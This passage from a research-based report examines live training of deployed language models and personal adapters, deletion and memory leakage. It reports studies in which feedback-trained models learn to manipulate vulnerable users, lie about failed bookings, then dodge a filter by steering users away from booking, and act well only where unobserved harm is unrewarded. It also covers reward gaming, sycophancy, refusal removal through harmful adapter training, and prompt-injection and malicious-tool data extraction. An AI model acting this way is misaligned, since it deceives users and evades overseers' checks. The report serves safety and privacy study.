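drift = average of Σ P_now(answer) × log(P_now(answer) / P_evaluated(answer))

The KL divergence between two models is zero if they give every answer the same probability. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, which supports using it as a warning sign. But averaging across users can hide a change that affects only a few of them. If a model's behavior changes drastically for 2% of users, with a divergence of 3, and stays the same for everyone else, the average is only 0.06. A slight change in tone for all users could produce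 the same average. To detect the manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed, a developer would have to measure drift separately for different kinds of users.

Monitoring the model's internal activations might reveal a change sooner. The Initiative imagines identifying perhaps 50 internal features that produce refusals and checking them after each update. It notes that researchers lack mature tools for tracking such features as a model learns, but some early results are encouraging. In *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found directions in two small models' activations that corresponded to traits such as sycophancy. The distance a model moved along a direction during fine-tuning correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with the change in that trait. This method can detect only traits the developer has thought to look for.

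The Initiative also proposes separating stable safety components from the parts that learn. This takes more than freezing some of the weights, because an adapter leaves all the original weights intact but changes the calculations they take part in. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that deliberately harmful adapter training could almost eliminate refusals in Llama 2-Chat 70B.

### Adding safety data

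Developers can mix examples of safe behavior into each update. In the 2023 paper *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred such examples, about 3% of the training data, made fine-tuned models substantially safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

This approach did much less in the feedback simulations. Williams and colleagues used safety examples for up to 75% of the training data, but the model still learned most of the harmful behavior. A likely reason is that safety examples can restore safety training that a model is forgetting, but when users' ratings reward manipulation, the examples compete with that reward. The model can satisfy both by behaving well in ordinary conversations and badly with the users who reward it. The safety data even improved scores on some benchmarks while leaving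 the harmful behavior in the therapy scenario largely unchanged.

The effect of safety training also depends on its timing and content. Shao and colleagues gave an Absolute-Zero model extra safety training after it had finished teaching itself, but its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. In Anthropic's study of cheating, safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. Safety training for a coding agent should therefore include examples of long sessions with files and tools.

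Filtering the users' feedback addresses the problem more directly. Williams and colleagues had another model reject harmful conversations before training, and this often helped. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to detect.

### Whether users expose cheating

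Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users notice when the model fails to do their work, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

Some evidence supports their view. Cursor found and corrected both of Composer's tricks, and its A/B test showed small improvements. Feedback can also teach caution. In the prompt injection experiments, an agent became much harder to hijack after a simulated user praised it for leaving unrequested tasks alone. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's tests but failed within days of its public release.

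However, the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and cheating casts doubt on that. Users can expose a failure only if they see it and dislike it. A programmer soon notices when an assistant asks too many questions, but may use insecure code for months without noticing the flaw. The simulated travelers could not see that their booking had failed, and the vulnerable users in the therapy scenario liked the harmful advice.

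The speed of updates also matters. OpenAI began rolling back the GPT-4o release about three days after completing it. In that time, a model updated every five hours would have gone through 14 updates, each trained on conversations in which the model was already flattering users and on ratings from people who enjoyed the flattery.

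## Keeping what is learned about a user outside the shared weights

A vendor can personalize a product without writing anyone's data into shared weights. It can train a separate adapter for each user, train a removable module for each organization that supplies data, or leave the weights unchanged and keep notes in external memory.

| | Adapter per user | Removable module | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|
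| What it holds | Small weight changes learned from one person | Billions of weights trained on one owner's data | Text, such as chats, facts and summaries |
| Who can read from it | The user, the operator and anyone who copies the file | Everyone who queries the model while the module is on | The user, the operator and any outside service the agent passes notes to |
| How to delete | Erase the file | Take the module out of the model | Erase the record and everything derived from it |
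| What users lose | Other people's corrections | Part of the benefit of joint training | Other people's corrections |

Learning separately for each user suits preferences and project details better than general skill, partly because users don't benefit from each other's corrections. If a popular software library renames a function, Cursor's loop could learn the new name from some customers' corrections and pass it on to everyone. With separate adapters or notes, each customer has to make the same correction. One person also supplies little feedback. Cursor needed large batches to see progress, although in the ETH Zurich experiments 50 interactions were enough to teach a small model one simulated user's style.

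### The size of an adapter

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

adapted weights = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers. Adapting four such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 128 × 131,072, or about 16.8 million, parameters, as many as one of the original matrices contains. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter occupies about 34 MB, and a million users' adapters occupy about 34 TB. A million full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would occupy 16,000 TB.

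Real adapters are similar in size. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank-16 adapter with 17.4 million parameters, taking up 35 MB. Its base model, Qwen3-1.7B, is smaller, but they adapted more of the matrices.

An adapter can still hold a lot of private information. At the 2 bits per parameter mentioned earlier, this one could store 4.2 MB, or roughly 700,000 words of plain text. A thief would need to copy only one small file. If the base model is public, the thief could then load the adapter onto a local copy and query it without limit.

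### Remembering conversations in an adapter

In *On the Way to LLM Personalization*, Magister, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) tested whether an adapter could replace a stored chat history. They turned 100 conversations into questions and answers and trained a single adapter for Llama 3 8B on them, one conversation at a time. The adapted model correctly answered 81.5% of 200 yes/no questions about the conversations, compared with 83.5% for a system that searched stored text, a difference of four questions.

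However, the method was fragile. With an ordinary training loss, accuracy was 41.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Doubling the number of passes over each conversation made the model incoherent, and it scored zero.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, propose updating each user's adapter overnight. A language model extracts facts from the user's conversations and writes roughly 20 short practice dialogues for each fact. The system then trains a rank-16 adapter on these dialogues. They tested this on ten simulated software projects, each with one long conversation and three continuations. With no notes in its input, the adapted Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 80.4% of questions about the original conversation. A model that relied on repeatedly summarized text answered 36.8%. The model answered 90.1% with the whole original conversation in its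 input and 11.8% with no information.

Repeated summarizing is a weak baseline because it discards most of the text each time. Dennis and colleagues did not compare their adapters with a searchable store, but the near tie in the 100-conversation test suggests that the adapters' advantage over one would be much smaller. They estimate the cost at about $5 per user per night, or $5 million a night for a million users. Training on a consumer graphics card took 8.2 hours.

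Python's standard library has a function called hmac.new(), but one of the example lessons is that it doesn't, so the system was training a false claim into the adapter. With a separate adapter for each user, only one user would get the wrong advice, and that user could find and correct the mistake in the list of extracted facts.

### Forgetting under repeated updates

Dennis and colleagues limit forgetting by training a fresh adapter on all the facts each time, which means keeping the facts. If the operator keeps updating the same adapter instead, it can end up worse than none. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, divided the work of 100 researchers into five successive periods and asked Gemma 3 4B to write abstracts in each researcher's manner. These are the scores for word overlap with what the researcher actually wrote (ROUGE-1):

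| Method | Period 1 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.302 | 0.298 |
| Adapter trained on the latest period only | 0.321 | 0.318 |
| Adapter updated on all data so far | 0.319 | 0.282 |
| SPRInG | 0.346 | 0.351 |

SPRInG updates the adapter on only 30% of each period's examples, favoring those it has not yet learned. It also keeps up to 50 difficult examples as text and retrieves them when they are relevant. Slightly more than half of its average gain over the unpersonalized model came from the retrieved text. Deleting a user's information would therefore require removing it from both the adapter and the stored examples. On product reviews, the adapter updated on all examples declined less and stayed slightly better than no personalization.

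How much an adapter forgets also depends on the base model. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained one adapter on central bank statements, then science questions, then arithmetic, using models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Between the end of the first task and the end of the third, average accuracy across the three tasks fell from 0.522 to 0.320 for Gemma and from 0.537 to 0.485 for Llama, but rose from 0.524 to 0.591 for Qwen.

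Forgetting does not explain all of the decline. All three models became worse at arithmetic immediately after training on it, perhaps because the examples gave final answers without the intermediate steps. The study also used public test questions instead of users' data.

### When deleting an adapter deletes the data

If an adapter is the only thing the vendor trained on a person's data, deleting it gives the same result as exact unlearning, without retraining. Removing the adapter's update, BA, leaves the shared weights, W, as they were before the person arrived.

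*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft AI that stores what it learns about each user in a separate directory of 2 to 5 MB. The directory contains a small adapter and other personal settings, such as adjustments to the model's style. All users share the base model and a set of expert adapters for subjects such as code and security, and no user's data enters these shared weights.

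To verify deletion, the researchers ran the model without a user's directory and compared its answers with saved answers from the unpersonalized model. The answers matched within the chosen tolerance in 82% of cases on one model and 89% on another. Both sets of answers came from the same weights and differed only through random sampling, so the failures do not mean that personal data remained, and the passes are weak evidence of deletion. Halving the tolerance cut the pass rates to 24% and 17%, and raising it by half increased them to 97% and 99%. The guarantee comes from keeping personal data out of the shared weights, so an auditor would learn more by looking for other copies of the directory.

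Merging breaks that guarantee. To let users benefit from one another, a vendor might average n people's adapters into the shared model:

new shared weights = W + (1/n) × (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ)

If Anna's adapter is B₁A₁, erasing its file leaves (1/n) × B₁A₁ in the merged model that everyone uses. The vendor can subtract that term exactly, apart from rounding, but only if it does so before deleting the file or training the merged model further.

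Distillation also lets data survive a deletion. An adapter usually stops working well when the vendor changes the base model, and Apple changed its on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. Heirloom uses distillation to move a user's preferences to the new model. In one test, the old personalized model suggested tags for stored film descriptions, and the phone trained a new adapter to reproduce those suggestions. The new adapter scored within 1.7 percentage points of one retrained on the tags the user had actually chosen.

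The phone did not need to keep the user's tags because the old adapter had already learned them, so deleting the tags before an upgrade does not keep the preferences out of the new adapter. If a vendor distilled many personal models into a shared one, erasing the personal adapters afterward would leave the shared model unchanged. Borkar and colleagues found that a distilled student inherits few of the passages its teacher memorized. That finding offers limited reassurance here, because the purpose of this distillation is to pass on what the teacher learned about the user.

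Training one adapter on many people's data brings back the original problem. *U-CAN* (2026) points out that removing one person's data exactly requires retraining the adapter on everyone else's, which is often impractical to do for each request. Deleting a single chat from a personal adapter poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Dennis and colleagues' method handles this fairly well, because the operator can remove the chat and the facts drawn from it before the next nightly rebuild. An operator who discarded the conversations after training could only delete the whole adapter.

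### Modules that an operator can switch off

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for organizations to contribute to a model without handing over their data. The model is a mixture of experts: its layers contain several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Each organization receives a frozen public model and trains its own expert to work alongside it. The organization also trains a vector that the router uses to decide when that expert is relevant. Removing the expert and its vector removes what the model learned from that organization's data.

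The full model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion at a time, with four of its eight experts active. The four inactive experts account for the difference, so each has about 4.25 billion parameters and takes up 8.5 GB. Shi and colleagues trained each on 50 billion tokens. A module this size could suit a publisher or a hospital group but is far too large for one person.

Keeping the data separate reduced performance somewhat. In a test with three specialized experts (math, code and educational text), the public model averaged 36.9 across the benchmarks, and FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the data together reached 51.5 with about twice the training compute, so FlexOlmo kept about three-quarters of the improvement. With equal compute, joint training scored 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo. In the larger model, switching off the news expert made news writing worse but had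 little effect on unrelated tasks.

One optional step weakens the deletion guarantee. After combining the experts, the developers can tune all the router's vectors together on public text chosen for its resemblance to each owner's data. If an owner later withdraws, that tuning may still slightly affect the other vectors. The developers can prevent this by skipping the step, which lowered the average score by 1.1 points, or fix it by repeating the step without the departed owner.

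While an expert is switched on, anyone who uses the model may be able to extract some of the expert's training data. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 math documents by prompting models with the documents' openings. They recovered 1.6% from the math expert alone and 0.7% from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never seen the data. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

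### What external memory leaks

An agent's external memory may contain a user's exact words, and the agent is designed to look them up. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how the form of the notes affects what an attacker can extract. They placed canaries, in the form of random session tokens, in 500 simulated chat histories, then questioned the agent both as a user and as someone trying to extract the tokens. Recall is the share of ordinary questions the agent answered correctly, and extraction is the share of canaries it revealed word for word:

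| What the memory stores | Gemma 3 12B, recall | Gemma 3 12B, extraction | GPT-4o-mini, recall | GPT-4o-mini, extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Key personal facts | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| One sentence per session | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

Summarizing messages into key facts cut extraction by about 60% and lowered recall only slightly. Retrieving less text was a worse defense. With full messages in memory, retrieving one passage instead of six lowered extraction on Gemma from about 0.90 to 0.47, but also lowered recall from 0.66 to 0.46.

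Summarizing probably helps less with information that matters to the user. A summarizer can easily leave out a random token, but it is supposed to keep personal facts such as a diagnosis or a home address.

Commercial services usually tie each memory to one account, so another customer cannot query it. But the agent may still include remembered details in its requests to outside tools. In simulations in *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a malicious tool extracted 80.0% of the stored records from agents built on GPT-5-mini when there was no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0% after 20 triggers. In deployments with many users, the attacker could also link the extracted records to the people they came from, so operators also need to restrict what an agent may send to each tool.

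An agent can also leak what it has stored about a user through email. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) used data about invented people to audit five commercial agents. In a proof-of-concept test where Google's Gemini could send messages, the leakage rate to outside recipients was 31.9%, and the leaks included highly sensitive details.

Memory may also lead people to reveal more. In simulations in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), agents with memory leaked more personal information in later sessions than agents without it, but they also gave better answers. Filtering reduced both the leakage and the quality of the answers. In a pilot with eight people, the researchers could infer more about every participant when memory was on, even though they had told participants not to state those details.

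### Deleting a memory and its copies

Deleting a message from external memory can leave its information in a summary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 chat histories. When the memory stored key facts as well as messages, deleting only the message left the canary (a planted test string) recoverable from the summary in about 20% of cases, the same rate as deleting nothing. The rate fell to zero when they also deleted the summary, blanked out the canary in it, or rewrote the summary from the cleaned messages.

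Zero failures in 50 histories is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% (3/50, a common rule of thumb). The test also detected only exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that a small model writing an agent's memory copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into derived notes. Copies may also remain in the search index, backups, and parts of the database file that the software has marked as free but not overwritten. The paper proposes encrypting every note with a key computed from the keys of its sources. Destroying one message's key then makes every copy of the notes derived from it unreadable.

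Deleting every summary that draws on a deleted message can destroy far more than the user intended. If a summary draws on 137 messages and the user deletes a random 1% of all messages, the summary survives with probability 0.99^137, or about 25%. This matches the reported loss in a system whose summaries typically drew on more than a hundred messages, where forgetting 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the derived notes. Rewriting the summaries would save the rest of their content, but only if the operator still has the other messages.

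Either approach needs a record of which notes came from which messages. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that an agent cannot delete faithfully without such a record. With one, a developer could apply a strict test like the one in *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), which compares an agent that saw the information and then deleted it with an agent that never saw it.

Commercial products do not yet delete user data this thoroughly. *FORGETMENOT* found that complete deletion greatly reduced leakage, but all five agents tested still leaked something afterwards. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT users can view, change and delete saved memories, but must delete chats, files and data in connected apps separately. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) points out that Mem0, a memory service for AI agents, relies on the application to keep deletions consistent.

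### Where the advantage over weights fails

External memory can leak more readily than weights, but users and operators can read, correct and erase its notes. They lose that control over information once it leaves the store. Erasing a note does not recall an email the agent has already sent or remove a record that an outside tool has copied. Inspection is also less useful when people cannot read the form in which the system keeps its notes, or when the system has no record of where the notes came from.

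When an agent uses a note about a user, it places the note in the model's input and may repeat it in an answer or a file. If the vendor then trains on that session, as Cursor does with Composer sessions, the update may write the note into the shared weights, and erasing the note would not reverse the update. If the vendor removes the information from the weights but leaves the note, the agent can read it again in the next session, and training can write it back. *Agentic Unlearning* therefore proposes coordinating deletion in both places. The vendor could more simply leave sessions that used personal notes out of shared training, but it would then lose much of the feedback from its regular customers.
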